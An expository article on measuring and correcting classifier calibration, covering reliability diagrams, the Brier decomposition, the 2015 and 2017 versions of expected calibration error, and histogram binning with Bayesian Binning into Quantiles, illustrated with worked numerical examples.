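# Binned calibration error and recalibration by histogram binning: Naeini et al. (2015) and the multi-class work that followed

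## What does it mean for a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or scans into diseased and healthy. Most classifiers also attach a probability to each answer. These probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the event happens, so that among all the emails given a 70 percent chance of being spam, 70 percent are spam. Many trained classifiers are not calibrated. One old way to measure and correct this is binning, which means grouping predictions with similar probabilities and counting how often the event occurred in each group. In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), Mahdi Pakdaman Naeini, Gregory Cooper and Milos Hauskrecht introduced the expected calibration error, which became the most used measure of miscalibration in machine learning,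 and a correction method that builds on an earlier one called histogram binning.

### Scores, logits and the three data sets

With two classes, let the label Y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A neural network first computes a real number z, the logit, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

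A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88. With K classes the network computes K logits, and the softmax function turns them into K scores that add up to 1:

score of class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The formula ensures that the scores are positive and sum to 1, but they need not match any real-world frequency.

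A developer who recalibrates a classifier uses three separate sets of labelled cases. The developer fits the model on the training set, learns a map from its scores to better probabilities on the calibration set (many papers call it the validation set), and measures how well the result does on the test set. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images, for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing.

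Recalibrating a classifier on its training set works poorly, although it saves data. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, explain that most modern models already look well calibrated on the cases they were fitted to, and that their scores on new cases are distributed differently. A correction learned on the training set would therefore change little.

Post-hoc recalibration learns such a map while leaving the model unchanged. The map needs only the model's predictions, so it works on any classifier, including one whose internals are inaccessible. But Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a large benchmark of recalibration methods, that calibration sets tend to be small. A very flexible map would fit the noise in them.

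### The two-class definition and the reliability diagram

Write S for the score. A two-class classifier is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p, for every score p that it gives.

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, among the cases with score p, the event occurs with frequency p. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation of it. Over many days with an 80 percent forecast of rain, it should rain on about 80 percent of them. One dry day does not make the forecast wrong, because calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions.

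A network's scores vary continuously, so hardly any two cases share exactly the same score, and we can't directly measure how often the event happens among cases with score p. The usual solution is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, say ten of width 0.1. For each bin, the analyst computes the average score and the fraction of cases in which the event happened, then plots the fraction against the average score in a reliability diagram. A calibrated classifier's points lie close to the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

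An early table of this kind, made by the meteorologist Hallenbeck in 1920 and reproduced by Silva Filho and colleagues, groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 6 of the 18 forecasts between 30 and 39 percent (33 percent), which is about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the forties (53 percent) and 8 of the 13 in the fifties (62 percent). Those points are above the diagonal, so the forecasts put the chance of rain too low. Only two forecasts were at 80 percent or higher, and it rained both times. They make two points at the very top of the diagram, but each is based on a single forecast and so is almost no evidence about calibration. The diagram doesn't show how many cases are behind each point, so people often print a histogram of the scores underneath.

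Points below the diagonal mean the event happened less often than predicted. Two common patterns are overconfidence and underconfidence. An overconfident classifier gives scores that are too extreme. When it gives 0.9, the frequency may be 0.7, and when it gives 0.1, the frequency may be 0.3. Its points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident classifier gives scores that are too close to the middle, so its points lie below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

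Some reliability diagrams place each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's average score, which can hide miscalibration. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, four instances have score 0, and the event happens in one of them. Another four have score 1, and the event happens in three. With two bins, the centres are 0.25 and 0.75, so both points land exactly on the diagonal even though every score is off by 0.25.

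### Proper scores

The reliability diagram judges predictions in groups. A proper score is a penalty for each single prediction, averaged over the test set, and it needs no bins. The two most common ones, for a score s and a label y, are

Brier score: (s − y)²

log loss: −log(s) if y = 1, and −log(1 − s) if y = 0

"Proper" means that if the event has true probability p, the expected penalty is lowest for someone who reports p. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. The expected penalty is

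p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on s, and the square vanishes only at s = p. (Not every sensible-looking penalty passes. The expected value of the plain distance |s − y| is a straight line in s, so for an event with probability 0.7 the best report would be 1, and a forecaster would gain by exaggerating.)

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The Brier score of a single two-class prediction is at most 1, while log loss is infinite if the prediction gave zero probability to what then happened. Two proper scores can therefore rank the same forecasters differently, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) shows with solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a rival from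 Trinity College Dublin. But the Korean forecasts came last on log loss, with an infinite mean against the rival's 0.587. Berta and colleagues mainly use the Brier score because they consider log loss's infinite values a problem.

### Splitting the Brier score

A low Brier score can come from scores that match the frequencies, or from scores that separate the events from the non-events. The algebra above also pulls these apart. Take a group of cases that all have score s, and let o be the fraction in which the event happened. With o in place of p, the average Brier score in the group is (s − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all groups, weighted by their size, gives

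Brier score = calibration error (squared) + refinement error

where the first part averages (s − o)² and the second averages o(1 − o). Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, to ten cases each:

| Score | Cases | Events | Frequency o | (s − o)² | o(1 − o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.025 | 0.150 |

The Brier score is 0.175, of which 0.025 is miscalibration. The other 0.150 is there because each group mixes events with non-events.

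This two-part split goes back to Frederick Sanders in 1963. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) introduced a version with three terms, reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which became standard in weather forecasting. Reliability is the calibration part. Uncertainty is the variance of the event, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because 8 of the 20 cases were events. Resolution measures how far the group frequencies spread around the base rate of 0.4, here 0.09. Refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution, and 0.24 − 0.09 gives the same 0.150.

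The Brier score is convenient because its terms are squares, but the two-part split holds for every proper score, as Foster and Hart (2026) show with a short proof in *Proper Calibeating*. When the split is computed from bins and the classifier's scores differ within a bin, the terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, traces the difference to replacing the individual scores with their bin average.

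The split also shows how much recalibration can achieve. If every 0.9 in the table is replaced by 0.7 and every 0.2 by 0.1, the calibration part drops to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.175 to 0.150. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes this as changing the labels on the bins without changing which cases go in each bin. On new cases, the frequencies have to come from a calibration set and will be somewhat off. No relabelling can get the Brier score below 0.150, because cases that had the same score still get the same new one. Berta and colleagues state the general rule that recalibration never lowers refinement error. Refinement error stays the same if the map keeps different scores different, but can rise if the map merges scores.

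### Calibrated and useless

If all twenty cases are merged into one group, each gets the base rate, 0.4, as its score. The event happened in 40 percent of these cases, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated and its calibration error is zero by any measure. But its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the miscalibrated classifier's 0.175, because a constant prediction carries no information about which cases are events.

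Foster and Hart make the same point with a town where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100 percent on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days, and another announces 50 percent every day. Over any even number of days, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster announces 75 percent on rainy days and 25 percent on dry days. This forecaster is miscalibrated every day but has a Brier score of 0.0625, and most people planning a picnic would prefer these forecasts to the second forecaster's because they perfectly separate rainy days from dry ones.

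Ferrer and Ramos argue from cases like these that a classifier's probabilities should be judged by proper scores alone. They would use calibration measures only as a diagnostic during development, to check whether a recalibration step is worth adding. This seems right as an argument about ranking classifiers.

Miscalibration can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 4 units and a missed event a loss of 1. The best rule is then to act only when the probability is above 0.8. Someone who applies this rule to the scores in the table acts on all ten cases with score 0.9. Three of these are false alarms, for a total loss of 12 units. The true frequency in that group is 0.7, so with correct probabilities the same rule would have meant not acting, and the seven missed events would have given a loss of 7 units. Changing the group's score from 0.9 to 0.7 is enough to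 produce the better decision. This correction takes little work compared with training a better model, which is a good reason to measure calibration error separately.

### Maps from scores to probabilities

Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency of the event in that score's bin. Nearly every comparison also includes three other methods.

Platt scaling passes the logit through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

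q = σ(a·z + b)

In Platt scaling, the developer chooses a and b to minimise log loss on the calibration set. John Platt designed the method for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose raw outputs are distances from a boundary, not probabilities. Some software applies the formula to the score instead of the logit, and then no choice of a and b leaves an already calibrated classifier unchanged.

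Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Among all non-decreasing functions f, it picks the one that minimises the squared error on the calibration set:

Σ (f(s_i) − y_i)²

If the labels, sorted by score, are 0, 1, 0, 1, isotonic regression fits the values 0, ½, ½, 1, because it averages neighbours that are out of order. The fitted function is a staircase in which each step is the mean label of its region, so isotonic regression is a form of binning with edges chosen by the data, as *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) points out. Its calibration error is exactly zero on the calibration set, but this is weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on new data, since Ferrer and Ramos warn that the method overfits easily.

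Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for recalibrating neural networks, divides all the logits by a single positive number T before the softmax:

q = softmax(z / T)

The developer again picks T to minimise log loss on the calibration set. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other. With T = 2, for example, the scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier example become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. With two classes, this is Platt scaling with b = 0, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

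Temperature scaling handles any number of classes at once, but its goal is less clear when there are more than two. "Calibrated" then has several meanings, some stricter than others, and a classifier can meet one but not another.

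## How is the expected calibration error computed, and where did it come from?

A reliability diagram with ten bins shows up to ten gaps between what a classifier predicted and what happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest. Two different formulas are called ECE. The original, for two-class problems, compares the predicted probabilities with how often the event happened. Most papers today use one that compares a classifier's confidence with how often it is right. The two formulas can give quite different values for the same predictions.

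### The original formulas

In *Binary Classifier Calibration*, a preprint of January 2014, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced both measures. They used the same formulas in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in February 2015. The analyst sorts the test predictions into ten bins and computes three numbers for each bin i:

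- P(i), the fraction of all test cases that are in the bin
- o_i, the fraction of the bin's cases that are positive, meaning that the event happened
- e_i, the mean predicted probability in the bin

The two measures are then

ECE = Σ P(i) · |o_i − e_i|

MCE = the largest |o_i − e_i| in any bin

Suppose a test set has 100 cases, and their scores fall into three of the ten bins:

| Mean score e | Cases | Positives | Frequency o | Gap | P × gap |
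|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09, and the MCE is 0.15. "Expected" here means an average weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The absolute value stops a bin with too many positives from cancelling a bin with too few. Errors in opposite directions within a bin still cancel, because the formula only uses the bin's averages.

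The ECE and MCE are more informative together. The 2014 preprint includes a test on a charity's mailing list, where about 5 percent of the people had donated. A logistic regression, a simple two-class model, had an ECE of 0.449 and an MCE of 0.454. Because the average gap was almost as large as the largest, nearly all the cases must have been in bins with a gap of about 0.45. Since so few people donated, the model must have greatly overestimated people's chances of donating. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.004 and the MCE to 0.013.

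### Older measures of the same gaps

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, quotes the computer scientist Peter Flach's reminder that "calibration research predates machine learning". Two statistics older than ECE use almost the same quantities.

The reliability term of the Brier score averages the squares of the same gaps. For the classifier in the earlier Brier score table, that term was 0.025, and the ECE would be 0.15.

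The other is a test that the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published in 1980 for logistic regression, and which medical researchers still use. It sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and compares the expected number of events in each group with the observed number. With N_g for the number of patients in group g, the statistic comes to

HL = Σ N_g · (o_g − e_g)² / (e_g · (1 − e_g))

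The analyst compares this value with a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of gaps at least this large if the model were calibrated.

For the 100 cases above, the statistic is about 12.5. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, it would be 125, while the ECE would still be 0.09. The test measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, whereas ECE estimates how large the miscalibration is. Lane notes that any real model will fail such a test if the sample is large enough.

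The two measures added fairly little that was new. ECE keeps the gaps in units of probability, so 0.09 means an average gap of nine percentage points, and MCE is the largest gap in any bin. Naeini and colleagues cite neither Hosmer and Lemeshow nor any source on the Brier score. They describe the measures in one short passage, as statistics that summarise the reliability diagram, and spend most of the paper on their recalibration method.

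Medical researchers now report ECE and MCE alongside older measures. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a study of Brazilian health data, reports the Brier score, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, ECE and MCE for its risk models, and treats an ECE below 0.05 as high calibration accuracy. It uses the original form of ECE, which compares predicted with observed event frequencies.

### The change in 2017

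The original formula needs a positive class. Guo and colleagues worked with image classifiers that choose among as many as 1,000 classes, none of which is "the event". They kept only the highest score for each image, which they called the confidence, and recorded whether the predicted class was right. Their bins therefore hold confidences, and accuracy replaces the frequency of positives:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

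Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total number of test cases, acc(m) is the fraction of the bin's cases that the classifier got right, and conf(m) is their mean confidence. MCE is again the largest gap between acc(m) and conf(m). Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins in their experiments.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains the change as the original formula applied to a new two-class problem, where the event is "the classifier is right" and the classifier's highest score is the predicted probability of that event. This works for any number of classes, but it ignores the other scores. It measures confidence calibration, which is only one of the conditions that a multi-class classifier might have to meet. Class-wise versions of ECE check each class separately.

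Guo and colleagues credited both measures to the 2015 paper, and most later authors have done the same, although the 2015 formula differs from the one Guo and colleagues gave in 2017. Their paper set off a surge of interest in calibration, with about ten new metrics a year since then by Lane's count, and their formula spread with that interest. *Local Calibration* (2021) gives the accuracy-and-confidence versions of ECE and MCE and cites Naeini and colleagues for both. The tutorial *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) does the same for ECE.

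Some papers distinguish the two versions of the error. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the use of the highest class probability comes from Guo and colleagues, and uses the fraction of positives for two-class problems. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) makes the same distinction.

### The same predictions under both formulas

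The 100 cases from the table show how much the choice can matter. A two-class classifier predicts "positive" for scores above 0.5 and "negative" for scores below it.

The 40 cases with a mean score of 0.05 are negative predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95. Six of these cases were positive, so the classifier was right about 34 of them, or 85 percent. The 40 cases with a mean score of 0.95 are positive predictions, also with a mean confidence of 0.95, and the classifier was right about all of them. Under the 2017 formula these two groups share a bin:

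| Mean confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 20 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 74 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.02 |

The ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.05. The classifier was overconfident by 0.10 in its negative predictions and underconfident by 0.05 in its positive ones, and these errors partly cancel in the shared bin. The MCE is still 0.15 because the middle group has its own bin under both formulas.

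In a two-class problem with ten equal-width bins, the 2017 value can never be higher than the 2015 value. Each confidence bin combines two score bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1, and combining bins can cancel errors, sometimes completely, but never increase them. Suppose half the cases have a score of 0.15 and are positive 25 percent of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.85 and are positive 95 percent of the time. Every score is 0.10 too low, so the 2015 formula gives 0.10. But the mean confidence is 0.85, and the classifier is right 75 percent of the time in one half and 95 percent in the other. Its overall accuracy is therefore 85 percent, and the 2017 formula gives zero. If the positive class is a disease, this classifier understates every patient's risk by ten percentage points, and the 2017 formula doesn't detect it.

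*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* calls the use of the 2017 formula on two-class problems "quite unfortunate" because the original formula doesn't have this problem. The objection is sound, and an ECE for a two-class problem means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. The same is true of a cut-off such as the heart failure study's 0.05, since the 100 cases clearly fail to meet it under one formula and have an ECE of exactly 0.05 under the other.

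### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins cover equal intervals of probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of cases, so with 1,000 test cases and ten bins, the first bin holds the 100 lowest predictions. In the 2015 paper, the predictions are "sorted and partitioned", which could describe either kind. But in a second preprint from January 2014, with the same main title as the first, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht list the bins as intervals of width 0.1. Guo and colleagues also use equal-width bins.

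Equal-width bins work badly when the scores are crowded together. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1 holds 400 cases with a score of 0.92, of which 87 percent are positive, and 400 with a score of 0.98, all of them positive. The bin's mean score is 0.95 and its fraction of positives is 0.935, a gap of only 0.015. Two equal-mass bins would separate the groups, giving gaps of 0.05 and 0.02, which average 0.035.

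An equal-width bin may hold only a handful of cases. This hardly affects ECE, which gives such a bin little weight, but it can make MCE unreliable. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a recalibrated network had an ECE of 0.54 percent and an MCE of 72.64 percent. The bin with that gap can't have held more than about 75 of the 10,000 test images, because a larger bin would by itself have pushed the ECE above 0.54 percent. Guo and colleagues remark that MCE seems very sensitive to the binning and less suited to small test sets.

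Equal-mass bins avoid empty and nearly empty bins. Users of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test had already faced the same choice, between fixed intervals of risk and equal-sized groups. *A comparative analysis of predictive models of morbidity in intensive care unit* reports that analysts generally prefer equal-sized groups because none are empty. In machine learning, ECE with equal-mass bins is often called adaptive calibration error, as in *Labels in Extremes* (2024). However, an equal-mass bin can be very wide where scores are sparse, so that it averages over quite different predictions. The edges also depend on the scores, so two classifiers tested on the same cases usually get different bins.

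The number of bins matters with either kind. Merging two bins can lower the ECE or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If all 100 cases from the table go into one bin, the mean score is 0.53, the frequency is 0.56, and the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.03. At the other extreme, if every case has its own bin and every score equals its group's mean, the ECE is about 0.19. Most of that is not miscalibration at all, since a single case is either positive or not and no score strictly between 0 and 1 can match it. (Random variation in the bin frequencies pushes the estimate up in less extreme cases as well.)

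The formula does not determine the right number of bins. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* attributes this to the computation fitting a histogram binning to the test set and then measuring how far the original scores are from the binned ones. Because both steps use the same data, there are no fresh cases to show whether there are too many or too few bins. Authors mostly use 10 to 15 by convention.

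### Squared gaps

A common variant squares the gaps before averaging them. For the 100 cases, the 2015 formula with squares gives

0.4 · 0.10² + 0.2 · 0.15² + 0.4 · 0.05² = 0.0095

Some authors then take the square root, about 0.097 here, to get back to units of probability. The root is never smaller than the ordinary ECE. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, so the middle group accounts for a third of the ordinary ECE but almost half of the squared version. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* calls the absolute version ECE1 and the squared one ECE2, and uses the first E for "empirical" or "estimated".

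The squared version, without the root, is the calibration part of the Brier score, so it shows how much recalibration could lower that score. If all the cases in each group have the same score, the Brier score of the 100 cases is 0.1105, and correcting the three scores would lower it by 0.0095, or about 9 percent. An ordinary ECE of 0.09 can't be converted into a gain like this, because no similar breakdown of a score includes the absolute gaps.

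These choices can change which recalibration method looks best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared variants of the measure on five image collections, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that the methods' ranking depended drastically on the variant. Rankings were more stable with equal-mass bins, and the squared versions agreed with one another more than the absolute ones did.

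## How does histogram binning work, and what did the 2015 paper add?

Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency of the event in its bin. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) introduced the method with a fixed number of bins in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*. Naeini et al. (2015) added Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), which averages over many binnings so that nobody has to pick one.

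### The 2001 algorithm

Zadrozny and Elkan wanted to repair naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the attributes of a case as independent of each other within each class. Real attributes tend to be correlated, so naive Bayes in effect uses the same evidence several times, and most of its scores end up close to 0 or 1. It still tends to rank cases well, with the likelier positives above the less likely ones. The repair takes three steps:

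1. Sort the calibration cases by score and divide them into B bins with equal numbers of cases.
2. For each bin, record the edges and the fraction of cases that are positive.
3. For a new case, find the bin that its score falls in and return that bin's fraction.

Suppose there are eight calibration cases:

| Score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
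| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two bins of four cases and the edge at 0.5, every score below 0.5 becomes 0.25 and every score above it becomes 0.75.

These bins are equal-mass, so some papers call the method quantile binning. Guo and colleagues define histogram binning more broadly, with either equal-mass or equal-width bins. They also point out that a bin's observed frequency is the single value with the smallest squared error on the cases in that bin.

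Zadrozny and Elkan used ten bins. For most classifiers, they advised using a separate calibration set, smaller than the training set because binning has far fewer parameters to fit. They considered a separate set unnecessary for naive Bayes and used the whole training set both to train the classifier and to fit the bins.

Their main test used the charity mailing list from the earlier ECE example, where about 5 percent of people donated. The list comes from KDD-98, a 1998 data-mining contest, and has 95,412 people in the training set and 96,367 in the test set. A letter cost $0.68, so the best policy is to write to a person only if the probability of a donation times the expected amount exceeds $0.68. This policy requires probabilities because a ranking alone isn't enough to decide where to stop mailing.

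With raw naive Bayes scores, this policy earned $9,531 on the test set, less than the $10,560 that writing to everyone would have earned. Giving everybody the same 5 percent probability, so that only the expected amounts differed, earned $12,252. With binned naive Bayes scores, the policy earned $14,642, close to the $14,741 earned by the study's best method, a modified decision tree that beat the contest's winner.

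The squared errors differ much less. Converted to the two-class Brier score, they are 0.0506 for raw naive Bayes, 0.0476 after binning and 0.0480 for a constant prediction of 5 percent. Zadrozny and Elkan conclude that profit is a more useful basis for comparison than squared error. Because differences on a single split of one dataset could be due to chance, they repeated the test on a second dataset, from the CoIL challenge, where binned naive Bayes had the lowest squared error of all the methods they compared.

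### What a single binning costs

The user has to choose the number of bins, and the 2001 paper gives no rule for it. With 1,000 calibration cases, ten bins hold 100 cases each, and a frequency near one half has a standard error of about 0.05. With a hundred bins of ten cases, the standard error is about 0.16. Fewer bins make the frequencies less noisy but the probabilities coarser, since B bins can return at most B different values.

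Fixed bin edges can also give nearly equal scores very different probabilities. In the eight-case example, a score of 0.49 becomes 0.25, while a score of 0.51 becomes 0.75, the same probability that a score of 0.95 gets. A 2012 method, adaptive calibration of predictions, avoids fixed edges by building a separate bin around each new score. But as Naeini and colleagues explain, it needs a confidence interval for every prediction, so it only works with classifiers that can supply one, such as logistic regression. It also uses only one bin per prediction, always centred on the score.

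Binning also creates ties, which weaken the ranking. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. In the eight-case example, the positive case originally scores higher in 15 of the 16 positive-negative pairs, for an AUC of 0.94. After binning, six pairs are tied and one is in the wrong order, so the AUC falls to 0.75.

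The loss is usually far smaller with more data and more bins. On the charity data, Naeini and colleagues found that histogram binning lowered the AUC of logistic regression from 0.613 to 0.610. The ties matter most to someone who needs only the top of the list. Zadrozny and Elkan's highest bin contains a tenth of the list, and everyone in it has the same probability, so a charity that can write to only 2 percent of the list can't use these probabilities to choose among them. It can break the ties with the original scores if it has kept them.

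### How BBQ averages binnings

BBQ builds a range of histogram binnings that differ in their number of bins, and then averages their outputs. Binnings that fit the calibration labels better get more weight. All of them are equal-mass, and for N calibration cases the number of bins B runs over the range

N^(1/3) / C ≤ B ≤ C · N^(1/3)

with C = 10 in the experiments. For 1,000 cases this means 1 to 100 bins, and for 100,000 cases roughly 5 to 464. The cube root comes from earlier theory on classifiers that use equal-width histograms. When the boundary between the classes is smooth enough, a number of bins proportional to N^(1/3) gives these classifiers the best possible worst-case rate of learning. Naeini and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for equal-mass bins, and leave the proof open.

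To weigh the binnings, BBQ treats the true frequency of the event in each bin as unknown. It starts from a Beta distribution, a standard prior for an unknown number between 0 and 1. The two parameters of this prior act like imaginary cases counted in advance, α positives and β negatives. For bin b they are

α = (N′ / B) · p_b

β = (N′ / B) · (1 − p_b)

where p_b is the midpoint of the bin and N′ is the total strength of the prior, set to 2. A binning therefore starts with two imaginary cases, shared equally among its bins. Within each bin, the imaginary frequency is the bin's midpoint, so before any data arrive the map roughly leaves the scores as they are.

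Suppose the bin holds m positive and n negative cases. If the true frequency were θ, these labels would have probability θ^m · (1 − θ)^n. Averaging this over the Beta prior gives a closed formula, the marginal likelihood of the bin:

L_b = Γ(α + β) / Γ(α + β + m + n) · Γ(α + m) / Γ(α) · Γ(β + n) / Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers and satisfies Γ(x + 1) = x · Γ(x). The score of a binning is the product of L_b over all its bins. The score needs no prior term because BBQ gives every binning the same prior probability.

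The formula is easier to understand as a series of predictions. Go through the labels in a bin one at a time, and before each one predict a positive with probability

(α + positives so far) / (α + β + cases so far)

L_b is the product of the probabilities that these predictions gave to the labels that occurred. Finer binnings don't automatically score higher, because the frequency in each bin has to be learned from that bin's few cases, and the early predictions are often poor.

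The prior strengthens this effect. With 100 bins, each bin starts with only 0.02 imaginary cases. After a single positive, a bin near 0.5 predicts another positive with 99 percent probability, so a negative would reduce the binning's likelihood by a factor of about 100. A very fine binning can therefore get a large weight only if nearly all its bins hold a single class.

The calibrated probability for a new score is the weighted average

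q = Σ w_i · q_i, with w_i = Score(M_i) / Σ Score(M_j)

where M_i is the i-th binning and q_i is its estimate for the bin that contains the new score. This estimate includes the imaginary cases, so it is (m + α) / (m + n + α + β) instead of the plain fraction m / (m + n). Because the binnings have their edges in different places, the average usually moves in many small steps instead of a few large ones.

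Naeini and colleagues also describe an optional step that drops weak binnings. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest, S_1, S_2 and so on, and keeps the first k binnings, where k is the first position at which

(S_k − S_(k+1)) / σ² ≤ 0.001

and σ² is the variance of the scores. Their text speaks of looking for sharp drops in the scores, but the printed rule stops at the first drop that is small enough. If the two best binnings were almost tied, it could keep only one of them.

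The 2015 method, BBQ, averages over only some of the possible binning schemes, although Guo and colleagues describe it as averaging over all of them. For 1,000 cases with different scores, it considers at most 100 binnings, one for each number of bins. There are 2^999 possible binnings, because each of the 999 gaps between neighbouring cases in the sorted list may or may not have a bin edge.

### A worked example

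The eight cases from before can illustrate the weighting with just two of the binnings BBQ could use, one with a single bin and one with two bins split at 0.5.

With one bin, the midpoint is 0.5 and α = β = 1. The labels in order are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the predictions give them a joint probability of

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · 1/5 · 4/6 · 2/7 · 3/8 · 4/9 = 1/630 ≈ 0.00159

With two bins, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, and each bin starts with one imaginary case. In the lower bin, α = 0.25 and β = 0.75, and the labels 0, 0, 0, 1 have probability

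0.75/1 · 1.75/2 · 2.75/3 · 0.25/4 ≈ 0.0376

The upper bin mirrors the lower one and has the same value, so the two-bin score is 0.0376² ≈ 0.00141. The weights are then about 0.53 for the one-bin model and 0.47 for the two-bin model.

For a new case with a score of 0.8, the single bin gives an estimate of (4 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.5, and the upper of the two bins gives (3 + 0.75) / (4 + 1) = 0.75. The weighted average of these estimates is about 0.62. Histogram binning with two bins would have returned 0.75, but eight cases with one exception in each bin are weak evidence that the score predicts the outcome.

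Now suppose the four low scores all have label 0 and the four high scores all have label 1. The single bin still holds four positives and four negatives, so its likelihood is still 1/630. Each of the two bins now has a likelihood of about 0.564, and their product is 0.318. The two-bin model gets more than 99 percent of the weight, and a score of 0.8 is recalibrated to about 0.95. Plain histogram binning would return exactly 1, and the log loss would be infinite if the case turned out negative.

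### The 2015 experiments

Naeini and colleagues first tested BBQ on simulated data in which an oval boundary separates the classes. They used the same 1,000 cases for training and calibration, and another 1,000 for testing. They trained two support vector machines, one with a linear kernel, which is limited to a straight boundary, and one with a quadratic kernel, which allows a curved one. RMSE in the table is the root mean squared error, the square root of the Brier score.

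| | Uncalibrated | Histogram binning | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: AUC | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Linear: RMSE | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Linear: ECE | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Linear: MCE | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Quadratic: AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic: RMSE | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
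| Quadratic: ECE | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic: MCE | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With a straight boundary, the classifier ranked cases no better than chance. Its scores were still informative, because the event was common in some score ranges and rare in others, but the event's frequency did not rise steadily with the score. Binning can capture this pattern because it estimates the frequency in each bin separately. Platt scaling and isotonic regression miss it because they never assign a lower probability to a higher score.

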